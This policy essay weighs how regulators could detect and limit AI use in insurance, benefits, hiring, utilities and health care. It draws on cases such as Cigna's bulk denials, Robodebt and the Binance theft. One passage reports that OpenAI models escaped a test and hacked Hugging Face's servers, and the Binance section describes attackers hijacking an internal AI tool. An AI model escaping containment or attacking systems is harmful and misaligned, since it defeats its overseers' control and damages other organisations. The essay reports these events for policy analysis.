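Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had doctors sign refusals in bulk. The news organisation ProPublica, investigating with The Capitol Forum, found that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. When a claim didn't match the list, the program sent it to a medical director to deny. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. One director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

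Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anybody from getting care. The company didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Members later brought a class action, described in The Hospitalist, alleging that Cigna had broken a California rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review of each claim.

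The program was a matching list that Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier, not modern AI. A use tier that defined AI as software that learns from data would not have covered it, even though patients would have had the same complaint if Cigna had used a language model.

The case also suggests that a regulator should look at a company's internal performance records. Many states already required a doctor to review such claims, and formally a doctor had reviewed these. The evidence against the company came from its own monthly scorecards, which recorded how many cases each director had cleared and which a regulator could have demanded at any time.

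Even without scorecards, a regulator can work out how much time reviewers have. Suppose an insurer has ten reviewers who each work 140 hours a month, and they handle 60,000 cases between them:

10 × 140 × 60 minutes ÷ 60,000 cases = 1.4 minutes per case

If a proper review takes ten minutes, the insurer would need more than 70 reviewers. The regulator could check whether it had enough from payroll records and case counts, without reading any files. This check can rule out proper review but can't confirm it, because reviewers with enough time may still approve everything.

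### How often reviewers catch AI's errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what a machine recommends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves. The crews also cross-checked less when the automation was present.

In newer experiments, researchers plant errors in supposed AI output and count how many of the errors people find. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand. The workers corrected 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the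 errors they could not recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

An official checking a benefit claim would probably have the same difficulty. They would easily see a wrong date of birth, but could miss a misapplied rule about savings because it reads like the rest of the recommendation.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure. The extra work led them to reject fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. In a benefits office, software that lets officials approve with one click but makes them write a paragraph to disagree might have a similar effect. An inspector could see this difference in effort by watching somebody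 use the software.

Several experiments have found that experts also defer to AI, though they might do better than online workers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair score, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had.

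When the score was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair score on average. The error was an estimated 22% larger for teachers who thought it came from an AI. When the score was too high, the label made no significant difference. If benefits officials behave the same way, they will be worse at correcting an AI that refuses too many claims than one that approves too many, and wrongful refusals are the errors a use tier most needs review to catch.

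Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

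Training hasn't solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. These scores average all six cases, so the drop on the three flawed ones was probably larger.

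The planted errors affected 30% of the later mammograms in one medical experiment and half of the patients in the other, far more than a regulator would tolerate in real use. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many errors reviewers would miss in a hospital. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, though, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct recommendations has less reason to check the next one.

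There is also evidence that people and AI can work well together. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a creditor has met the legal requirements to win a case that the debtor hasn't contested. With the assistant's citations to the documents, reviewers were 6% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They also made 62% fewer errors about how much the debtor owed when the lender wrote off the debt. The citations may have helped because they led reviewers to evidence they could check, which a score or diagnosis alone doesn't provide.

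Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors. Half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method also uses more AI to supervise the AI, and the light could turn green for an error that all the models share.

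Not everybody defers to AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports that judges in one study followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, and that other studies found frequent overrides. But overrides don't necessarily correct errors, and the review notes evidence that some may reflect judges' own racial bias.

### What an override rate can show

Organisations could record how often reviewers reject an AI's output, and a regulator could compare this override rate with the AI's error rate. Suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong and reviewers override 0.5%. Even if every override fixes an error, they correct at most a tenth of the errors:

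0.5% ÷ 5% = 10%

In 60,000 cases, the model would make 3,000 errors and the reviewers would override it 300 times, so at least 2,700 errors would go uncorrected. If half of the overrides replaced a correct result, the reviewers would have caught only 150 errors.

To tell whether AI made the decision, the regulator needs to know the error rate. The organisation's ordinary records won't contain it because they don't show which approved results were wrong. A second team would have to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. The sample must include cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, because those are the cases where errors were missed.

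A useful log would record what the reviewer did, when and why, and any later correction, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends. Organisations could then distinguish between errors that reviewers caught, errors they accepted, correct results they changed needlessly, and unclear cases they passed on. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions an inspector could ask, including how the system logs overrides and whether more than one person oversees each case.

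The organisation should also keep whatever the AI read. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, an opinion piece, warns that a document may contain machine-readable material that influences the AI but isn't visible to a reviewer.

If a regulator simply set a target for how often reviewers override the AI, managers could meet it by telling staff to reject one case in twenty, whether or not anything is wrong with it. A better test is to plant errors and see how many the reviewers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring this with and without the machine's help, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

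For example, a regulator could slip 100 claims with known errors into a benefits office's queue. If officials caught 40, their true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%, an estimate precise enough to show that review was failing. The regulator would have to intercept these claims before anyone received a wrong decision. At the waterworks, it would run the test on a simulator so a missed error couldn't affect the water supply.

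An operator who has to work out and record a chlorine dose before seeing the AI's recommendation loses much of the time the AI is supposed to save. An organisation could require this in only one in twenty cases, chosen at random. That would take a twentieth of the extra time, and would still keep operators in practice and show how often they would have chosen differently from the AI.

Two AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A regulator should therefore test each system together with its reviewers, rather than set one review quota for all systems with similar accuracy.

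### New York's law on hiring tools

A regulator can start an override audit only once it knows that an organisation uses AI. New York City's experience with Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, suggests that a regulator can fail to learn this. The law covers automated tools that screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool unless they make sure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices, and they must publish a summary of the audit's results.

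For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found reports from 18 and notices from 13, or about 5% and 3%. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, and some may have sent notices by email, so these figures don't show that they broke the law. But neither the students nor applicants could tell which employers had complied.

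The main reason is the city's definition, under which a tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The department's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people reached from other factors.

Suppose two employers buy the same program to score applicants. One gives the score half the weight and the CV and interview a quarter each, so it needs an audit. The other gives all three equal weight. Because the score doesn't outweigh any other criterion, the second employer can decide that the audit requirement doesn't apply. It doesn't have to disclose that decision or show that its managers follow the formula. If a manager interviews only the twenty highest scorers, the score alone eliminates everyone else, whatever the official weights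 are.

Employers also have reasons to avoid publishing an audit. The law requires an audit but doesn't forbid using a biased tool. However, a published audit that shows bias could help an applicant sue under discrimination law. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for publishing nothing at $547,500 a year and notes that discrimination cases can cost much more. It found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. Employers with worse results may have kept them private.

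Gerchick (2025) found 44 public audit reports by early November 2024, more than the students found but still very few for a city the size of New York. Consumer Reports, which took part in the 2024 study, concluded in its summary, *New Research*, that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city department had examined bias audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY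 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Most applicants can't tell whether a program rejected them, so they have little basis for a complaint, though the low number may have reassured the department. *Null Compliance* had blamed the law, saying it gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded instead that the law allowed proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it.

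The department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including demonstrations of the tools and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. So it will probably get better at examining employers who publish an audit but remain unaware of those who don't.

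A use tier could avoid this by requiring every organisation in a covered sector to file a declaration, including those that use no AI. If a company said it used none and an inspector later found some, the regulator could punish the false statement without proving how much a score influenced a decision. The EU AI Act partly does this by requiring providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption to register their systems. The declaration should cover any program that scores, ranks or recommends, and the regulator should decide whether the program makes decisions.

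### AI that arrives in a software update

An organisation's honest declaration about its use of AI can be out of date a month later. Suppose a benefits office buys software to store its case files. The vendor later adds an AI feature that ranks claims by urgency, and officials start at the top of the list. The office is now using AI, though it never decided to and its managers may not have noticed.

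The purchase contract is the best place to deal with this. Procurement rules could require vendors to announce any new AI feature in advance, deliver it switched off, and let the customer or a regulator test it before anyone turns it on. GovInsider's article recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that later changes are visible. At the waterworks, an inspector could compare a digital fingerprint of the controller's software with that of the approved version. If an update had replaced the fixed rules with a model that learns, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

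Fingerprints don't help much with software that runs on the vendor's own computers, because the vendor can change it without installing anything at the customer's site. The customer has to trust the vendor to announce changes, or run the same test cases every month and compare the answers. A small water company may have too little bargaining power to make a large vendor agree to announce changes. A use tier could solve that by requiring vendors to do so. Local Law 144 instead put its duties on employers, although vendors build and maintain most of the tools.

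Urgent security fixes need an exception, since a utility that waited six weeks for approval might leave a known weakness open to attackers. The vendor could install the fix immediately, as long as it kept AI features out of the same update.

### Staff who use AI without permission

A claims officer with 40 files to finish might paste one into a chatbot on a personal phone and copy the answer into the official form. The office's log would then record a human as the author of the decision, and the contract with the software vendor would be irrelevant.

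Registers of AI tools do little to reveal unreported use, because they contain only the tools that managers know about and choose to report. City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. A longer list helps show what an agency has bought, but not how many tools are missing.

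Network logs would record visits to a chatbot from an office computer, but not from a phone. An inspector would probably learn more by picking a few of an official's recent refusals and asking the official to explain each one with the file open. An official who weighed the evidence should be able to point to the document that settled the case, while one who copied an answer may struggle, especially if the answer referred to a rule that doesn't exist. This takes perhaps an hour per official and works whichever program the official used. An honest official who decided a hundred similar claims that month could have forgotten this one, so a poor explanation should lead to a closer look at the files before any penalty.

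Offices can also reduce the temptation to use unapproved AI by providing an approved tool with proper logs for tasks such as finding the relevant rule. A total ban on AI would rule this out and might push staff to use AI on their phones, where the regulator can see least.

### Open-weight models on local computers

Even with usage records from the companies that run popular chatbots, a regulator could miss some AI use, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) and run it on a local machine. No outside company then has a record of its use, and the network log has none either, because no data leaves the building.

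Organisations often have good reasons to run AI models locally. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Colorado's labour department tested AI that suggested questions for officials to ask about unemployment claims. The researchers used open models inside the department's secure computing environment because claimants' records weren't allowed to leave it. A rule against local models would therefore push agencies towards sending private data to outside companies.

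The same project shows that local AI can be easy to audit when an organisation wants it to be. The researchers recorded how many seconds officials took and how they edited the AI's suggestions, and compared them with officials who worked without the AI. The officials who used the system rated it highly, but their work was neither better nor faster than the other group's, so asking staff whether an AI tool helps is evidently not enough without also measuring its effect.

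None of this helps against an organisation that wants to hide a model. An inspector can look for powerful graphics chips or large model files on its servers, but a small model fits on an ordinary laptop. Employees are the most likely source of evidence in such cases, so a use tier should protect those who report hidden AI. Cigna's lawyers had approved its system, and the company had used it for years before former employees and leaked documents exposed it.

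### Making the organisation prove who decided

Since a regulator often can't prove that AI made a decision, the law could require the organisation to prove that a person did. If a benefits office couldn't show which official had examined the evidence and why they refused the claim, the law would treat the refusal as automated and void it. The SCHUFA ruling already lets European courts treat a credit score as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, even if the lender formally makes the final decision, but somebody still has to establish how strongly the lender relied on the score.

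Access to records would matter most to people who challenge a decision, because they rarely have it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists employment disputes by how much access the challengers had to a system's data. A US government agency with full access won $365,000 in an age-discrimination case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. Challengers with no access failed in their claims against Uber over deactivated drivers and against LinkedIn over pay. These few cases can't establish that access decided the outcome, and the Uber drivers also had to go to arbitration. But it is hard to see how anyone without access to a program's records could prove that it made a decision.

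Ordinary lawsuits would still be too weak to deter a company that makes many small refusals. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to its matching list after estimating in 2014 that it would deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. In one corporate document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such a denial. At that rate, about 890 patients would appeal, and even if they all won, the company would keep roughly 95% of the savings.

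A penalty would have to reflect all the decisions that weren't properly reviewed, not just those that were challenged. The regulator could estimate the number from a random sample. If 60 of 100 sampled refusals had no evidence of review, it could fine the insurer for about 60% of its refusals that year and order it to decide them again. The insurer could reduce the fine by producing better records, so it would have a reason to keep them.

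Liability is less useful at the waterworks, because a wrong chlorine dose could make a whole town ill before anybody went to court. But inspectors also have the most to check in advance there.

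## What would keeping AI out of essential services prevent, and what would it cost?

Enforcing a use tier would take inspectors, records and considerable staff time, so the tier is worth having only if it prevents serious harm. Automated decisions have already caused such harm on a national scale in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering benefits.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on each fortnight's earnings, but the tax figures often covered a whole year. A program spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt wherever the average was higher than the reported income.

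Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, so the program would have calculated:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

It would have assumed that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work, and she would have had to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount. A royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel".

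Robodebt used a simple algorithm rather than modern AI, so a use tier limited to software that learns from data would not have applied to it, or to Cigna's matching list. Covering all automated decisions would have done some good. Before the scheme, officials looked into roughly 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the program sent out about 20,000 letters a week. Officials who had to examine every file could not have kept up that pace, and some would have noticed that a claimant had no job in the weeks in question.

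But the program did its arithmetic correctly. The mistake was in the rule, which people had chosen despite legal advice that cast doubt on it. Officials told to use averages would also have raised unlawful debts, though more slowly.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, with the help of one of its own AI tools. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) draws on Binance's incident report for the sequence:

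1. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered program. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, which hold customers' money.
2. In September, a fake job interview led a second engineer to download malicious code onto a work computer.
3. On October 20, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. One of these held a token that let its user deploy software.
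4. On October 29, they ran a script that got Binance's signing service to authorise transfers out of its wallets.

The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Cybore chief executive Ori Segal said the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the overly broad permissions, needed no language model.

The thieves gained access through an internal AI tool at Binance. The tool never approved a payment, so a ban on AI decisions would have left it in place. A cryptocurrency exchange may not count as an essential service, but banks have internal AI tools too.

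The theft does show that whoever takes over a program also gets its permissions, a danger that a ban would reduce. A security specialist explained in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals even though its keys did not leak. If AI at a waterworks can only display a recommended dose, someone who hijacks it can mislead the operator but can't operate the pump.

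### When many utilities share a model

Customers can cope with a failure at one utility more easily than with the same failure at all of them. Suppose 20 power companies each use AI that has a 1% chance of responding badly to a rare kind of storm. The average number of failures is the same whether they use 20 unrelated systems or one shared model, but the failures are spread very differently:

| | Chance that at least one company fails | Chance that two or more fail | Chance that all 20 fail |
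|---|---|---|---|
| **20 unrelated systems** | 18% | 1.7% | Practically zero |
| **One shared model** | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When a single company is in trouble, its neighbours can usually send power and repair crews, unless they are in the same trouble themselves. Real cases would fall between the two rows, because different models learn from similar data, and companies set up the same model in different ways.

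Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it already happens with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres on the same day.

A shared model can also be withdrawn suddenly. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that the American order against Anthropic in June took two models offline worldwide three days after one of them went on sale. A European hospital that relied on one of these models for triage would have lost access to it, even if the model worked and the hospital had used it properly.

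A ban on AI decisions would prevent a fault in a shared AI model from disrupting several utilities at once, though the utilities would still share operating systems and conventional control software. A regulator could get part of the benefit by limiting how many utilities in a region rely on the same model.

### Attackers outside the rules

Restrictions on AI use in essential services would bind a power company but not the people attacking it. Attackers who use AI against a grid look for flaws in ordinary software, and those flaws exist whether or not the company uses AI.

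POWER's *Project Glasswing*, an article for the electricity industry, gives examples of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do in April 2026. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that often runs firewalls. It also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of a machine. Many grid operators run control systems that are decades old and can take days to install a fix.

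The speed of AI-assisted attacks makes this worse. The security company Palo Alto Networks told its customers that the fastest ones now go from first access to stolen data in 25 minutes, while the average business takes days to notice an intruder. The company has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the break-in at Hugging Face was also over before anybody knew whose AI was responsible.

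Taking AI out of a control room does remove one target, the AI itself. It leaves all the others.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

A ban would do the most harm where AI does a job better than the people who would otherwise do it, and diagnosis may be one such job. In a study Microsoft published in Science in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through the same simulated cases.

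*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, explains the method. Each case starts with a short description of the patient. The physician or the AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and reveals only what they ask for. This is closer to real practice than a multiple-choice exam, because a doctor who doesn't ask about a recent trip abroad won't learn of it.

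IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results for both sets of cases:

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% correct | 36% correct |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% correct |

The system also chose tests that would have cost about a half to a third as much as those the physicians ordered.

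The gap is large, but the comparison favors the AI in some ways. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the study had generalists work alone on the first set, although specialists or teams usually handle cases that hard. The emergency set included only admitted patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. It therefore doesn't test whether AI can tell who is safe to send home. Clinicians checked 71 of the emergency records and corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the unchecked records have a similar error rate, both scores are less exact than they look. When a file didn't contain an answer, the simulation could supply one that nobody had observed in the patient.

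Even a strict use tier would let AI suggest a diagnosis while a doctor decided, so these results don't directly show how much accuracy the tier would lose. On the hard cases, doctors would score 83% if they always accepted the suggestion and 36% if they always ignored it. The tier would reduce accuracy by whatever doctors lost by rejecting correct suggestions, less what they gained by catching wrong ones. The study didn't measure this, since nobody in it worked with the system. A total ban on AI in hospitals would lose the full 47 percentage points on these cases.

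Doctors seem willing to change their minds when AI disagrees with them. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which 67% of physicians who had advised against treating a patient reversed their decision after AI suggested the opposite. That helps patients only when the AI is right. Peter Brodeur, who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI diagnosis, says in the same article that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good. MAI-DxO factors in the cost of each test, which may explain why it ordered cheaper ones.

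Microsoft plans to try the system with consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, alongside their normal treatment, and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. A strict use tier would allow this trial, because the AI wouldn't decide anything.

### Is a forecast a decision?

AI has also improved hurricane forecasts. Google DeepMind's published results suggest that its model gives coastal towns about one more day of equally reliable warning than earlier models did. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately, on average, than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

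A hurricane forecast, like the waterworks' forecast of demand, isn't a decision as long as a person, such as a mayor, chooses how to respond. It becomes one if a power company programs its network to cut power to a coastal district whenever the predicted wind exceeds 150 kilometres an hour.

A regulator could distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that makes one by asking what happens if nobody acts. The AI has informed the decision if the power stays on until an engineer cuts it, but has made the decision if the power goes off unless an engineer objects. Under this test, a use tier would apply to the automatic cut-off but not to hurricane forecasting. A total ban on AI in emergency services would give up the extra day of warning that forecasting provides.

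Even with this test, a mayor has less reason to disagree with forecasts as they improve, and would have trouble defending a decision to ignore the best one available. The mayor still has to judge whether the town can empty its hospital in time, which the forecast can't determine.

### Defending systems with AI

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and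 health care.

Repairing the flaws took longer than finding them. By May 22, the people who maintain open-source software had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts flaws of every severity and reports that 97 of 1,596, or about 6%, had been patched. Anthropic notes that most were still within the customary 90 days for repairs, but that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

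The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to judge its results. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, did check 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious, so the model overstated the danger in more than a third of them.

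A ban on all AI at a power company would stop this work, but a ban only on letting AI make decisions would allow it, as long as engineers chose which repairs to install.

Hugging Face used AI to defend itself in July 2026, when OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into its servers (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. The company first tried to analyze the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the company didn't have to send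 the stolen credentials in the records to anyone outside.

One argument against keeping open-weight models out of essential services is that a hospital under cyberattack might be unable to use a hosted model and forbidden to use a local one. Vetted access to hosted models would help. Anthropic has a programme that removes some safeguards for verified security professionals, but the hospital would need to join before an attack.

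AI defences may also need to make decisions. If a program detects an intruder in a utility's network at night, it can disconnect the affected computer immediately or wake an engineer, who may take most of the 25 minutes that a fast attack needs. Under a strict use tier, it would have to wait for the engineer if the computer was part of the essential service. A sensible exception would let AI disconnect an office computer, which an engineer can reconnect in minutes, but not shut down a pumping station. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance expanded its use of AI to detect suspicious behaviour even after thieves had turned one of its AI tools against it.

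### Holding back several generations of models

Defenders' access to the strongest models depends partly on the rule governing their release. In early July 2026, soon after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argued against long delays in release.

It gave two reasons. First, if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power over everyone else. Second, society adapts best when AI improves gradually, so releasing all the accumulated progress at once would cause chaos. For example, a bank that gets a slightly better model every few months can adjust its fraud checks each time. If three generations of improvement arrived in one week, fraudsters would get them too, and the bank would have little time to adjust.

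The Economist also doubted that a permanent block could work, because Chinese developers were only months behind and most published their weights. It accepted a period of evaluation followed by a staggered release, starting with trusted institutions.

The reply is that delay allows time for repairs. CEPS puts the lag between a closed frontier model and an open equivalent at about six months, and calls it a possible window for defenders. A serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. A volunteer who took two weeks per flaw and fixed them one at a time would repair 13 in six months, which is enough for a project with ten serious flaws but not for one with fifty. Users would then have to install the repairs.

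The window also directly helps only organizations that are given access. CEPS notes that early access to Mythos went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for it. A small waterworks without access would benefit only from repairs its suppliers made.

The two arguments can both be right because they concern delays of different lengths. A delay of a few months gives maintainers time to fix the flaws a new model finds. If the delay lasts several model generations, each additional month adds less protection, because attackers can eventually get an open model that finds the same flaws. Meanwhile, the gap between those with access and those without keeps growing.

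A strict development tier would make the choice harder. If nobody could use a model before its release, no company would gain power from it, but a project like Glasswing would be illegal and the flaws would stay hidden until attackers had the model too. Giving vetted defenders early access would let repairs begin before release, but it would also create the privileged group that The Economist warns about.

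People who favour some control over release disagree about who should have it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory testing like that for aircraft, with the power to block or reverse an unsafe release. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, answers that a licensing body would concentrate too much power over a technology with many uses, and would attract pressure from the industry and its opponents. He proposes that private organisations verify developers' safety claims.

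### Narrower choices than a ban

A legislature could also let AI make some decisions and restrict how it makes them. It could require operators to keep a manual fallback, limit what AI may change, or approve AI in stages, sector by sector. These measures address different harms:

| Harm | Ban on AI decisions | Manual fallback | Limits on what AI may change | Staged approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
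| **Wrongful debts or refusals on a large scale** | Slows them, if officials really review each case | Little help, because nobody knows to switch | Helps if AI may approve claims but not refuse them | Likely to reveal them in a trial |
| **Attackers hijack an AI tool** | Helps if the tool could act on the service | Shortens the disruption | Reduces what attackers can reach | Little help |
| **A shared model fails everywhere** | Prevents it | Keeps the service running | Makes each failure smaller | Exposes fewer places at first |
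| **Outsiders attack with their own AI** | No help | Helps the service recover | Little help | No help |

A manual fallback works only if staff have practised it. At Binance, thieves were still moving money nearly four hours after the first theft, partly because the company had to invent procedures for revoking their access, according to iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*. A utility could switch its AI off for one shift a month to see whether staff cope. A hospital that has dismissed its triage nurses can't rehire them in the hour after the software fails, so operators must keep paying enough skilled people to run the service without AI, which removes much of the saving from using it.

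Limiting what AI may change would sacrifice fewer of its benefits than keeping it out altogether. A waterworks could let AI set the chlorine dose between 0.8 and 1.5 milligrams per litre and change it by no more than 0.1 an hour, with both limits enforced by a conventional controller that the AI can't reprogram. This would limit the damage a faulty or hijacked model could do before somebody noticed. Such limits are harder to set on a power grid, where small changes add up. If one model ran 1,000 battery sites and could change the output of each by only one megawatt, it could still shift 1,000 megawatts at once, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

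Staged approval would add a step to the sandbox trials suggested earlier for hospital triage. After tests on past cases and alongside staff, the AI would make decisions at a few sites before a whole sector could use it. A trial of Robodebt that checked its debts against payslips would have exposed the error before most of the letters went out, if somebody had acted on the result. But three stages of six months each would take a year and a half, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

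How long a trial must run depends on how often the AI faces the situation being tested. If it makes no serious mistake in n independent cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 patients without a serious mistake, a hospital could say only that the rate was probably below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%. A busy emergency department sees 3,000 patients in a few weeks, but a grid may face only one severe storm a year, so no trial of reasonable length could show that AI handles storms safely. Engineers could simulate thousands of storms, but the simulations would include only the dangers their designers thought of.
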